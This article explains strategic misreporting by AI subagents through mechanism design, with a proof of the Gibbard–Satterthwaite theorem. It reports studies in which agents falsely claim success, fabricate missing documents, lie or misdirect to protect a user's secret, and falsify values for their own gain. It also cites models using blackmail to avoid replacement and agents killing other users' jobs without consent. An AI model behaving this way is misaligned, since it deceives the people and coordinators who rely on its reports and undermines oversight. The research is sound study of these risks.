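# Strategic misreporting by AI subagents and incentive-compatible preference aggregation

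## What is a coordinator asking for when its subagents report to it?

Many AI systems now consist of several agents. A coordinator, also called an orchestrator, splits a task into parts, assigns each part to a subagent, and combines the subagents' reports into one answer or decision. The coordinator is usually a language model but sometimes an ordinary program. The result can be no better than the reports. A report can be false because the subagent is mistaken, or because the subagent has its own objective and the false report may bring about an outcome it prefers. The second kind of false report is called a strategic misreport. Economists have studied strategic misreporting by voters, bidders and employees for more than half a century. Their field, mechanism design, looks for decision rules under which people with private preferences lose nothing by stating them honestly.

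Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a typical design. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan and starts three to five subagents, which search in parallel. Each subagent has its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and condenses what it finds. The lead agent then writes its answer from these summaries.

By design, a coordinator sees little of its subagents' work. In the software kit that Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documents, a subagent's tool calls and intermediate results stay inside the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a customer-support system in which one subagent reads over 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of order history and passes on the 50 to 100 that matter. By default, the kit also lets subagents start their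 own subagents, up to three layers deep, so the coordinator may receive a summary of summaries.

A subagent can report what it wants, what it knows or what it did. It reports a preference when it says which of several software designs it favors, and how strongly. It reports knowledge when it estimates the resources it will need, its ability or its confidence. It reports an action when it says "I ran the full test suite." The coordinator has different ways of checking each kind of report. It can score a forecast once the event has happened, and it can compare a claim about tests with the logs, though this takes extra work, but it has no similar outside record for checking a preference.

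A subagent's false report of what it did is not always strategic. Anthropic warns that subagents assigned to verify other agents' work often run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success. It recommends explicitly telling them to run the complete test suite before marking anything as passed. That is a sensible way to address carelessness, but it would do little to stop a verifier that gained something from falsely reporting a pass.

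### Hidden information and hidden action

In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows things the principal does not and wants something different. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue that multi-agent AI systems are principal-agent problems, with the coordinator as the principal.

The problem has two forms. With hidden information, which economists call adverse selection, the agent knows something relevant before the deal. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a car seller who knows how good the car is. With hidden action, or moral hazard, the agent does something after the deal that the principal cannot see, like an employee who slackens once hired. A subagent's report of what it wants or knows falls under hidden information, and its report of what it did falls under hidden action. Rauba and colleagues admit that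 the line is less clear for AI, since nobody signs a contract with a language model. They suggest treating deployment as the signing, so that a model that conceals its aims until deployment is a case of adverse selection, and a deployed agent that learns something and keeps it from the principal is a case of moral hazard.

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, work out a small model of hidden action. The agent chooses which language model to use and how many tokens to spend, and the principal sees only the quality of the output. The agent receives a share α of the output's value and pays for its own tokens. Suppose quality rises with the number of tokens x as M(1 − e^(−kx)), where M is the model's ceiling and k the speed at which it gets there, and let c be the cost of a token relative to the value of the work. The agent then does best by spending

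(1/k) · ln(αMk/c)

tokens, or none at all if αMk is no greater than c. With any share below the whole, it stops sooner than it would if it kept all the value. A low enough share can also tip it towards a cheaper, weaker model. Nobody has lied so far, but the agent now has something to lie about if the coordinator asks how hard it tried.

Subagents receive prompts, tools and documents that the coordinator does not automatically share, and Rauba and colleagues argue that full observation is impractical. Some of a subagent's reasoning happens inside the network, where a human overseer cannot read it, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Reading also takes time, and monitoring defeats its purpose if it takes longer than the task. Reading time is less of a problem for a language model acting as coordinator, but it cannot read another model's internal computation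 either, its context window is finite, and models tend to lose track of information in long contexts.

Rauba and colleagues argue that better monitoring would not necessarily remove this information asymmetry. Access to a model's internal states would not by itself reveal its intent, they say, because information can sit in representations that nobody knows how to interpret. Even if the asymmetry is not fundamental, they expect it to persist as long as monitoring takes resources, and if monitoring took none, there would be little reason to delegate.

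The argument from cost is the stronger of the two, since the other depends on how good interpretability research becomes. The remark about delegation goes too far, though, because Anthropic lists speed through parallel work and specialized instructions among the benefits of subagents, and both would remain if monitoring were free. Within one company's system, the asymmetry seems to be more a matter of cost than of access. The kit stores every subagent's transcript in a separate file, and a coordinator that distrusts a report could pay to have some of them read. Between companies, access is restricted on purpose. Google's *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* presents a standard that lets agents from different vendors collaborate even when they share no memory, tools or context. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists as a benefit that these agents are opaque, meaning they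 need not reveal their internal memory or proprietary logic. Better monitoring technology would not help much when the other party is entitled to refuse monitoring.

### Where conflicting objectives come from

Hidden information leads to misreporting only when a subagent's goals conflict with the coordinator's. A subagent with exactly the same goals would pass on whatever mattered. The most obvious source of conflict is that the agents work for different people.

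*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and five frontier models. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another. GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

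Conflict doesn't explain the whole gap. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%, which looks more like confusion than selfishness. In another setting, four agents competed to get code changes merged before a deadline. The teams captured about 80% of the best plan's value, while the coordinator captured just over 90%. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent whose first message cut the lowest-ranked change, the teams reached 97%. Agents determined to get their own user's change merged would have had reason to ignore that order, so much of the shortfall seems to have come from the lack of a shared ranking.

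Separate ownership also creates financial incentives. Sreenivas and Larson point out that an owner who bills by the token earns more when the agent is long-winded or overthinks easy problems.

Subagents with a single owner can also conflict, because designers give them different goals on purpose. Anthropic recommends using separate agents when the instructions would clash within one. For example, a compliance checker should follow rules more rigidly than a brainstorming agent. Each agent may then push the joint decision towards its own goal. The designer wants this up to a point, so that every consideration is taken into account, but it becomes a problem when an agent slants its reports to the coordinator to advance its goal.

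The last source is training, which may give a model goals that nobody assigned. Rauba and colleagues rely most on this source. They cite a 2025 report by Lynch and colleagues in which models from every developer tested, at least in some cases, used blackmail or leaked information when nothing else would prevent their replacement. Rauba and colleagues conclude that scheming, the covert pursuit of such goals, is rational when an agent has a divergent objective, has private information and knows it is being overseen. It is less certain that this conclusion extends to everyday subagents, because it assumes that agents act on their objectives as a utility maximizer would. Rauba and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that developers train and deploy these agents to optimize objective functions.

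*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested something close to that assumption. An agent could keep a local reward worth 0.35, or give it up and uncover a hidden hazard for a partner at a cost of k. If it uncovered the hazard, the team succeeded and the agent received a share α of the prize. This always helped the team, but the agent gained only if α was greater than 0.35 + k. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold almost perfectly, never helping when its share was just below it and always helping when its share was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the decisions where helping cost it more than it earned, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. So an agent whose incentives conflict with the team's may still act in the team's interest. But Fable helped less often in the full game, where the partner's moves were not scripted. Its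 rate of helping there fell from 55.6% when helping had no cost to zero when the cost was 0.40.

The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies such systems as cooperative, competitive or mixed-motive, depending on how closely the agents' objectives align. In a fully cooperative system, every subagent ranks the outcomes as the coordinator does. Each subagent does best by reporting honestly, because the coordinator will use the truth to choose the outcome they both prefer. Mechanism design is therefore unnecessary, and any false reports are errors to be fixed with better prompts, tools or checking. The same is true for a subagent that does not care about the outcome, or whose report cannot change it.

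### A choice among four designs

Suppose a coordinator must choose one of four software designs, A, B, C and D, with advice from three subagents. Their owner has told one to care about security, one about speed and one about cost. The table gives each agent's valuation, which is how much each possible outcome is worth to it. Each agent knows its own row, but the coordinator knows none of the rows.

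| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Speed agent | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost agent | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Welfare (sum) | 20 | 21 | 4 | 0 |

Welfare is the sum of all the agents' valuations of an outcome. B has the most, 21 against 20 for A.

The natural procedure is to ask each agent for its row, add up the numbers and pick the highest total. If all three are honest, B wins. But A is worth 10 to the security agent, and B is worth only 6. If it reports 4 for B instead, B's total drops to 19 and the coordinator picks A. The security agent gains 4, but the true total across the three agents falls by 1.

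The coordinator's procedure is a mechanism, a rule that turns reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. A dominant strategy is a choice that is at least as good for an agent as any other, whatever the other agents do. A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is a dominant strategy. Economists also call such a mechanism strategyproof or dominant-strategy incentive compatible. Adding up the rows is evidently not a truthful mechanism.

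In symbols, which follow Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, with small changes of lettering, vᵢ(a) is the value of outcome a to agent i. Each agent sends a message mᵢ, and m₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's messages. A mechanism consists of an outcome rule g and a payment rule pᵢ for each agent. If the agents send the messages m, agent i ends up with

vᵢ(g(m)) − pᵢ(m),

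the value of the outcome minus the payment. This form is quasilinear utility, and it assumes that payments trade one for one against outcomes. Where there are no payments, pᵢ is zero throughout.

A strategy sᵢ picks a message for every valuation the agent might have. It is dominant if, for every valuation vᵢ, every alternative message mᵢ and every m₋ᵢ,

vᵢ(g(sᵢ(vᵢ), m₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(sᵢ(vᵢ), m₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(g(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ).

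In a direct mechanism the message is simply a valuation, true or false. Write f for its outcome rule and w for reported valuations. The mechanism is truthful if, for every agent i, every true vᵢ, every false wᵢ and every set of reports w₋ᵢ from the others,

vᵢ(f(vᵢ, w₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, w₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(wᵢ, w₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(wᵢ, w₋ᵢ).

For the security agent's lie, the left side is 6 and the right side is 10, so the inequality fails. Suitable payments can make it hold.

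The condition is strong because honesty has to be a subagent's best option even when the other agents lie or send nonsense. A subagent therefore doesn't need to predict what the others will say, which suits agents working in separate contexts.

### The revelation principle

If a coordinator wants every subagent to have a dominant strategy, it can do as well by asking for valuations outright as by using rounds of bargaining, sealed bids or a debate among the subagents. This follows from the revelation principle. If any mechanism gives every agent a dominant strategy and thereby produces the outcome f(v) for each combination of valuations v, then some truthful direct mechanism produces the same outcomes with the same payments.

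The proof takes a few lines. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the dominant strategies in the elaborate mechanism. Build a new mechanism that collects a valuation from each agent, works out the message each agent's strategy would have sent, and runs the old rules on those messages:

f(w) = g(s₁(w₁), …, sₙ(wₙ)), with payments pᵢ(s₁(w₁), …, sₙ(wₙ)).

If agent i reports its true vᵢ, the new mechanism sends sᵢ(vᵢ) on its behalf. If it reports a false wᵢ, the mechanism sends sᵢ(wᵢ) instead. But sᵢ(vᵢ) was at least as good for the agent as any other message, whatever the others sent, so the lie cannot help. ∎

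A designer can therefore find out whether a rule for choosing among designs works when subagents are strategic by examining only truthful direct mechanisms. If none of them implements the rule, no negotiation protocol will implement it in dominant strategies either.

The principle does not guarantee that the direct version is practical. Four numbers are easy to send, but a subagent that might receive any combination of ten subtasks has 1,024 combinations to value. Nisan notes that mechanisms with several rounds can considerably reduce communication and computation. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes a similar point and adds that "truthful" covers only what the mechanism asks for. For example, a rule that gets all three subagents to state their valuations honestly gives the security agent no reason to be honest about whether it ran its tests.

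## Do AI agents misreport when it helps them?

AI agents misreport far more often when it helps them than when they have no particular reason to. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine recent models 1,532 tasks, each in two versions. The neutral version contains only routine requirements, and the induced version adds a reason to deceive without changing the facts, tools, materials or budget.

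The added reason takes one of four forms. Pressure is the threat of a bad consequence, as when an editor warns that missing a deadline means failure and possible replacement. Incentive is the prospect of a gain, such as a higher ranking. Opportunity is a gap in the checking. In one scenario, the system checks only that all attachments are present and relies on the agent's own report of the review. Conflict is a demand that clashes with honest reporting, such as a department's requirement to preserve its original conclusion on a claim without reopening the review.

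Xu and colleagues define deception as goal-directed behavior that misrepresents the actual situation through false or misleading statements or actions. The agent's statements or actions must differ from the information it has or from the state of its environment. Each task gives the agent the relevant facts, so if it claims to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file does not exist, ignorance does not excuse the claim. Claude Fable 5 judged the runs. Five volunteers also rated each case in a sample of 100, and the model's verdict matched their combined verdict 97% of the time.

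The tasks are of three kinds: using tools and reporting the results, writing and testing code, and long workflows in which new facts arrive and the agent may have to correct an earlier report. The table gives the percentage of deceptive runs for four of the models and the average over all nine, with the neutral figure before the induced one.

| | Tool use | Coding | Long workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
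| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2 → 36.8 | 1.6 → 31.7 | 1.5 → 47.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0 → 54.8 | 4.9 → 40.1 | 3.1 → 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.9 → 27.1 | 2.2 → 10.7 | 33.1 → 94.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3 → 36.0 | 20.4 → 64.4 | 58.3 → 83.3 |
| Average of nine | 9.8 → 51.3 | 9.7 → 37.3 | 31.3 → 87.0 |

For mechanism design, the rise in deception from neutral to induced workflows matters more than the overall rate. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never deceived in neutral long workflows but did so in nearly half of the induced ones. This fits its behavior in Malenfant's hazard game, where it followed its own payoff almost exactly. Claude Opus 5 already deceived in 58.3% of the neutral workflows. A rule that removed every gain from lying might therefore prevent most of Sol's false reports but less than a third of Opus 5's.

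Lack of ability can't easily explain the rise, since both versions contain the same facts. Obedience might explain some of it, because the inducements are sentences in a prompt, and an agent that preserves a department's original conclusion may just be doing what the department asked. Obedience is a weaker explanation for the effect of incentives, which produced the highest rate of deception on the tool tasks in eight of the nine models.

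Claude Opus 5 deceived less when it had more reasons to deceive, which doesn't fit the picture of an agent that weighs up its gains. Xu and colleagues took tool tasks that already contained an incentive and added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. The model's deception rate fell from 58.7% with the incentive alone to 19.3% with all four conditions, while its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of these runs contained safety warnings, which suggests that the model recognized the heavier inducements as manipulation. This result comes from one model and one order of adding conditions, but it means that a mild, ordinary-looking incentive may be more dangerous than a blatant one.

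### Why coding is different

Inducements raised deception least in coding. Xu and colleagues suggest that specifications and executable tests expose a gap between what an agent claims and what its code does. In medicine, law and finance, where a reader may have to reconstruct the evidence over many steps, deception rates under inducement were all above 72%.

The explanation is plausible, but two models are exceptions to the average. Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 deceived almost twice as often in induced coding tasks (68.1% and 64.4%) as in induced tool tasks (about 36% for both). This may be partly because the coding tasks count exploiting the tests as deception. An agent that makes a visible test pass without solving the problem has produced a false report that the test result supports. Xu and colleagues could detect this because they kept other tests hidden from the agent.

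The opportunity condition is better evidence that checking matters, because it weakens the checking and keeps the task the same. On the tool tasks, weaker checking raised deception in all nine models, which supports using the audits discussed in a later section.

### False reports with nothing to gain

On average, 31.3% of the neutral long workflows contained deception, so stated incentives can't explain all of it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already studied such false reports in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* They gave 11 models 200 simple tasks, each with an obstacle. For example, they disabled the file-reading tool, supplied an irrelevant file, or asked for a document that did not exist online. They also removed any explicit pressure from the instructions, and an honest agent only had to report what had gone wrong.

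Their definition compares the agent's report with its record. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full record of what the agent did and observed, and R its final report. The function Φ judges from either the record or the report whether the agent achieved the goal, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Since Φ is always 0 or 1, this happens only when the report indicates success but the record shows failure. The deception is "upward" because the agent reports to a superior, here a human user who sees only the report. The definition does not require a motive, so an agent that wrongly believed it had succeeded would also meet it.

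When the file reader was broken, agents failed to report it in anywhere from 27.5% of runs (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2). When the requested document did not exist, GPT-5 always reported a problem, while the other ten models failed to do so in 42.5% to 82.5% of runs. On average, agents fabricated the missing document and saved it in 45% of these runs. Guo and colleagues attribute GPT-5's result to OpenAI's specific training against deception. That training did not carry over to the broken file reader, which GPT-5 failed to report in 62.5% of runs.

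At least some of these agents had information showing that they had failed. In one run, the agent was looking for the dose of a drug, and its log contained the line "Dose found: None". The agent then picked a number and gave a plausible explanation for it. This hardly looks like an honest mistake, but the agent had no evident stake in the answer. Guo and colleagues attribute such behavior to habit, because training favors answers that look helpful and complete, and a tool error is just a line of text that the agent can treat as a minor glitch. In a sense, training supplied the incentive before the task began, so a coordinator can't undo it by changing how it rewards reports.

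Experiments with the prompts support the habit explanation. Many of the file-reading tasks required a fixed answer format, such as a choice among several options, which left no obvious place for "I could not open the file." When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement, the share of failures that DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus left unreported fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, and Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 also improved. A coordinator that requires a fixed format to make answers easier to process may therefore encourage false reports.

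An explicit instruction to report problems and not to guess also cut the rate of deception, from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek, from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi K2. These are large drops for one instruction, but a coordinator still couldn't rely on an agent that hides a quarter to a half of its failures.

Two later studies also suggest that agents misreport for reasons other than calculation. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents announced completion after very little exploration. An agent hiding its failures would have more to hide on harder tasks, so this looks like carelessness. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026),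 some models declared a task complete too early, while others reported finished work as unfinished, which brings an agent no obvious benefit. But the reports also shifted when the conditions for continuing changed and the actual progress did not, so they weren't just random noise.

### When nobody looks

Bad news may also fail to reach a coordinator because no subagent looked for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders. Each team's members ran on the same Claude model and shared a goal. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

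The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program, by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7. The gap was small for two weaker models. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed the harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix it when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. When they controlled for these three behaviors, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4. On a second task, a news recommender, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

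Srinivasan and colleagues measured the quality of the programs but not whether the coders' reports were true. Still, a manager who receives eight finished modules and no warning can't tell whether the coders hid a problem or never looked for one, and the remedy depends on which happened. The teams did best when the manager wrote a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the safety of the whole system. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Rewarding honesty would not have done much either, since the coders gained nothing by keeping quiet.

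### Agents with a stake of their own

Agents that represent different people have more obvious reasons to mislead. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated a company in which four employees let their personal AI agents divide up the work. Alice and Carol, both data scientists, privately refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them has to. Their agents learn this from private messages and have instructions not to reveal anything shared in confidence. Another employee's agent chairs the discussion and keeps asking what the actual obstacle is. Alice's agent can invent a reason, reveal the secret, decline to explain, or give in.

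Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of those, 41 made false claims and another 66 only misdirected, presenting a true consideration as if it were their real reason. For example, an agent might admit that Alice was unprepared to do the task without Bob but call it a chance for her to learn. The remaining 28 did neither, mostly by declining to explain. Most of the false claims started from something true, such as a real past project, and only 8 of the 41 cases were pure inventions. A coordinator that checked every statement against the records could catch the false claims but not the misdirection.

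The agents said openly which task they wanted but gave misleading reasons for wanting it. Similarly, the security agent in the four-design example ranked the designs honestly but understated the value of B. In both cases, the coordinator learns the agent's true order of preference but is misled about how strong the case for it is.

A variation on the experiment tests whether Alice's wish to avoid Bob affects how her agent handles a scheduling conflict. A colleague named George asks Alice for a meeting at 4 p.m., and Bob then proposes his own meeting for the same time, the only slot he has free. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted George's request and cited it as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash also did so in most runs, whereas Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash rarely did. When Taraz and colleagues removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually asked George to move the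 meeting instead.

This is some of the clearest evidence that agents misreport strategically, but the control that removes the wish to avoid Bob also removes the secret the agent has to protect. Secrecy did contribute in the main experiment, where the share of agents that made false claims or misdirected rose from 59% with no confidentiality instruction to 76% with the standard one. Most of the deception occurred even without the instruction, although Alice and Carol had still asked the colleagues they confided in to keep quiet. Telling agents never to lie on Alice's behalf did not reduce false claims, which 30 of 100 agents made with that instruction, compared with 28 without it.

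Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, gave an agent a private stake in the numbers it passes on. An AI coordinator sends a first drone a list of map cells and their true values, which range from −1 to 2. The first drone passes the list to a second drone that can't see the map. The second drone picks a cell, and the first then picks from the rest. Both have instructions to maximize the team's score first and their own score second.

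In one round, the four cells were worth 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the first drone had reported honestly, the second would presumably have taken the 2 and left the first with the 1. Instead, the first drone reported the 2 as a 0 and the 1 as a 2. The second drone then took the cell worth 1, and the first took the cell worth 2. The team still scored 3, so the lie moved a point from the second drone to the first without harming the shared goal.

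Over eight trials, 72 of the 128 reported values were false. In all four rounds of the trial that Huang and colleagues set out in detail, the first drone understated the value of the best cell, overstated that of the second-best, and then took the best for itself. This pattern suggests that the false values were not plain mistakes, though some may have been, since the paper describes no control in which the first drone had no score of its own. The false reports misled the other drone, as the coordinator already knew the true values. In *Trilemma*, by contrast, agents misled the AI agents in charge, the chair and the manager. The agents in *DECEPEVAL* worked for users and fictional workplaces and had no AI coordinator.

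### Can the receiver tell?

A false report does less harm if the coordinator learns not to trust its source. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this. A listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scouts. The scouts follow a script, and one lies at a fixed rate, so the test concerns only the listener. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it can find out because the reports partly overlap and a false one will eventually contradict an honest one.

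Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better. The strongest coordinators may therefore have some protection against false reports, but only if reports overlap. A coordinator that splits a task into separate parts to avoid duplicated work won't see the contradictions that would expose a lie.

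More suspicion can also make a group's decisions worse. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all shared favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Nobody lied in this test. The agents needed to speak up and to believe a lone dissenter, so an agent that discounts any report at odds with the majority would do worse.

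A coordinator may also judge a report by its tone. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, language models that act as judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent completed the task, and an agent that falsely claims success provides such a message. Some coordinators may not check the report at all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them."

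## Why can no voting rule make honesty always the best choice?

In the four-design example, the security agent got the outcome it wanted by understating what B was worth to it. The coordinator could instead ask for rankings and put them through a voting rule. Under the Borda count, a well-known rule, each ballot gives 3 points to the first of the four options, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and none to the last, and the option with the most points wins.

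The security agent honestly ranks the options A, B, C, D, and the other two agents honestly rank them B, A, C, D. The table shows the totals when the security agent votes honestly and when it lies. The other two agents vote honestly in both cases.

| Security agent's ballot | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (honest) | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 | B |
| A, C, D, B (false) | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 | A |

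The security agent can't rank A higher than first, so it ranks B last, below two designs it likes less. As before, it gains 4 and the group loses 1.

The other agents can misreport too. If the speed agent expects the lie and reports B, C, D, A, B wins again, with 6 points against 5 for A. If the cost agent does the same, B and C tie on 6 points, and an unlucky tie-break gives the group a design with a welfare of 4 instead of 21. Each agent's best ballot depends on what the others submit, so honesty is not a dominant strategy.

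Plurality voting, which counts only first places, can also reward misreporting. Here B wins by two votes to one, and the security agent cannot change the result. But suppose the three agents' favorites were A, B and C, and the coordinator broke ties alphabetically. A would win if all three voted honestly, so if C's supporter preferred B to A, it would do better to vote for B.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

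The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that this problem affects every reasonable voting rule. The economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved the same result in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (1974), which a journal published in 1975.

Suppose a rule picks a single option from the agents' rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and each agent may have any ranking. If no agent can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same agent's favorite among the options that can win is always chosen, whatever the others report.

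A dictatorship gives no agent a reason to lie, because the dictator gets what it asks for and nobody else's report matters. In the example, a coordinator that always followed the security agent would choose A, which is nearly as good as B. But it would also have to choose D if the security agent ranked D first, even if D were worthless to everyone else.

With only two options, agents have no reason to lie in a majority vote, since a false vote can only help the option they like less. A coordinator could therefore put just A and B to the vote, and B would win with every agent voting honestly. But the coordinator would have to choose the two finalists without using the agents' reports. If the reports determine the finalists, more than two designs can win overall, and the theorem applies to the whole procedure.

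The condition a coordinator can most plausibly avoid is that agents may have any ranking. It doesn't hold, for example, when all the agents' preferences follow a single scale from cheap to expensive. The other main option is to add payments.

### A proof

*Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001) gives a short proof that doesn't rely on any other theorem. The proof assumes that agents rank the options without ties. If the voting rule is truthful and one agent's change of ballot changes the winner from A to B, then the old ballot ranked A above B and the new one ranks B above A. I will call this the switching condition. If it failed, an agent whose true ranking was one of these ballots would gain by submitting the other. Moving an option that can never win therefore doesn't change the winner, so the proof can ignore such options.

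The first step is to prove monotonicity, which means that if A wins and some agents then change their ballots without any option overtaking A on any ballot, A still wins. We can consider the changes one agent at a time. If one agent's change switched the winner from A to B, the switching condition would require B to have overtaken A on that agent's ballot, which contradicts the assumption that no option did.

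The second step is to show unanimity, which means that A wins if every agent ranks it first. Since A can win, it wins for some set of ballots. If we move A to the top of every ballot in that set and then rearrange the options below it in any way, no option overtakes A, so A still wins.

It also follows that B cannot win if every agent ranks C above B. If B did win, we could move C to the top of every ballot. C was already above B, so no option would overtake B, and B would still win. But C would now be every agent's first choice, so by unanimity C must win.

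We can now find an agent with unusual power. Suppose every ballot ranks A first and B last, so that A wins. We raise B one place at a time to the top of the first agent's ballot, then the second agent's, and so on. The winner can change only when B overtakes A on some ballot, and then only to B. By the end, B is first on every ballot and wins, so some agent's change must have made B the winner. We call this agent the pivotal agent.

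The rest of the proof shows that the pivotal agent is a dictator. In the table, "earlier" agents are those whose ballots we changed before the pivotal agent's, and dots stand for the other options in any order.

| | Earlier agents | Pivotal agent | Later agents | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B A … | A B … | A … B | A |
| 2 | B A … | B A … | A … B | B |
| 3 | B … A | B A … | … A B | B |
| 4 | B … A | A B … | … A B | A |
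| 5 | … C B A | A C B … | … C A B | A |
| 6 | … C B A | A C B … | … C B A | A |

Rows 1 and 2 show the ballots just before and just after the pivotal change. Row 3 is row 2 after the earlier agents move A to the bottom and the later agents move A down to just above B. No agent moves any option from below B to above it, so B still wins.

In row 4, the pivotal agent puts A back above B. Only A has overtaken B, so the winner is A or B. If B won, the other agents could return A to its row 1 position without A overtaking B on any of their ballots, and B would win in row 1 too. But A wins in row 1, so A also wins in row 4.

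Row 5 brings in a third option, C. All the agents rearrange their ballots, but nothing overtakes A, so A still wins. In row 6, the later agents swap A and B. Since only B overtakes A, the winner is A or B. But every agent now ranks C above B, so B can't win, which leaves A as the winner.

In row 6, A wins although every agent except the pivotal one ranks it last. If the other agents change their ballots in any way and the pivotal agent reorders only the options below A, no option overtakes A on any ballot. A therefore wins whenever the pivotal agent ranks it first.

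The same argument works for any other option in place of A, so each option has an agent that can make it win by ranking it first. This must be the same agent for every option. If one agent could do this for A and a different agent for B, both could use their power at once, and A and B would both have to win. That one agent is a dictator. ∎

Only the last two rows need the third option. With two options, the argument stops at row 4. It has to fail in that case, because majority voting between two options is truthful.

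Reny shows that almost the same steps prove Arrow's theorem, an older result about combining individual rankings into a group ranking. Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, gives a different proof that starts with two agents. With two agents, a truthful rule that respects unanimity must always pick one agent's favorite. So if two subagents had different favorites and both ranked the same compromise a close second, the rule could never choose the compromise.

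### Scores

Rankings discard how strongly each agent prefers one option to another. A ranked ballot doesn't show that the security agent prefers A to B by 4 points, while the speed agent prefers B to A by 3. Asking for scores would let agents report this, but it would also give them more ways to lie. The security agent has already manipulated the sum by understating B, and it could also claim that A is worth 12, which would make A win 22 to 21.

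Limiting the numbers doesn't solve this. Suppose each agent has 100 points to divide among the designs. If all three divide them in proportion to their valuations, B beats A by about 144 to 130. If the security agent gives all its points to A, then A wins by about 174 to 111.

Using the median score instead of the sum doesn't help either, although a single extreme score can't move a median very far. Suppose an agent values A at 8 and B at 7, while the other two agents score A at 5 and 10 and both score B at 9. The medians are 8 for A and 9 for B, so B wins. If the agent raises its score for A to 10, A's median rises to 10 and A wins.

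*Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) proves that such failures are unavoidable. Its example is a voter who honestly rates two candidates 8 and 7 but does better by reporting 10 and 1. In its model, any truthful rule that produces a clear winner can depend only on how voters rank the candidates, not on how strongly they feel. The model has a very large electorate and lets groups of voters lie together, so it doesn't describe three subagents well. For small groups, the relevant result is a more general theorem in Gibbard's 1973 paper.

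### Debate

That theorem covers any procedure in which the participants' choices determine the outcome without chance. Gibbard calls such a procedure a game form. Each participant has a set of strategies, and a strategy can be a complete plan for every situation that might arise. A game form turns a combination of strategies into an outcome. Vlek (2009) explains in *Allan Gibbard* that it does not specify which strategy counts as honest.

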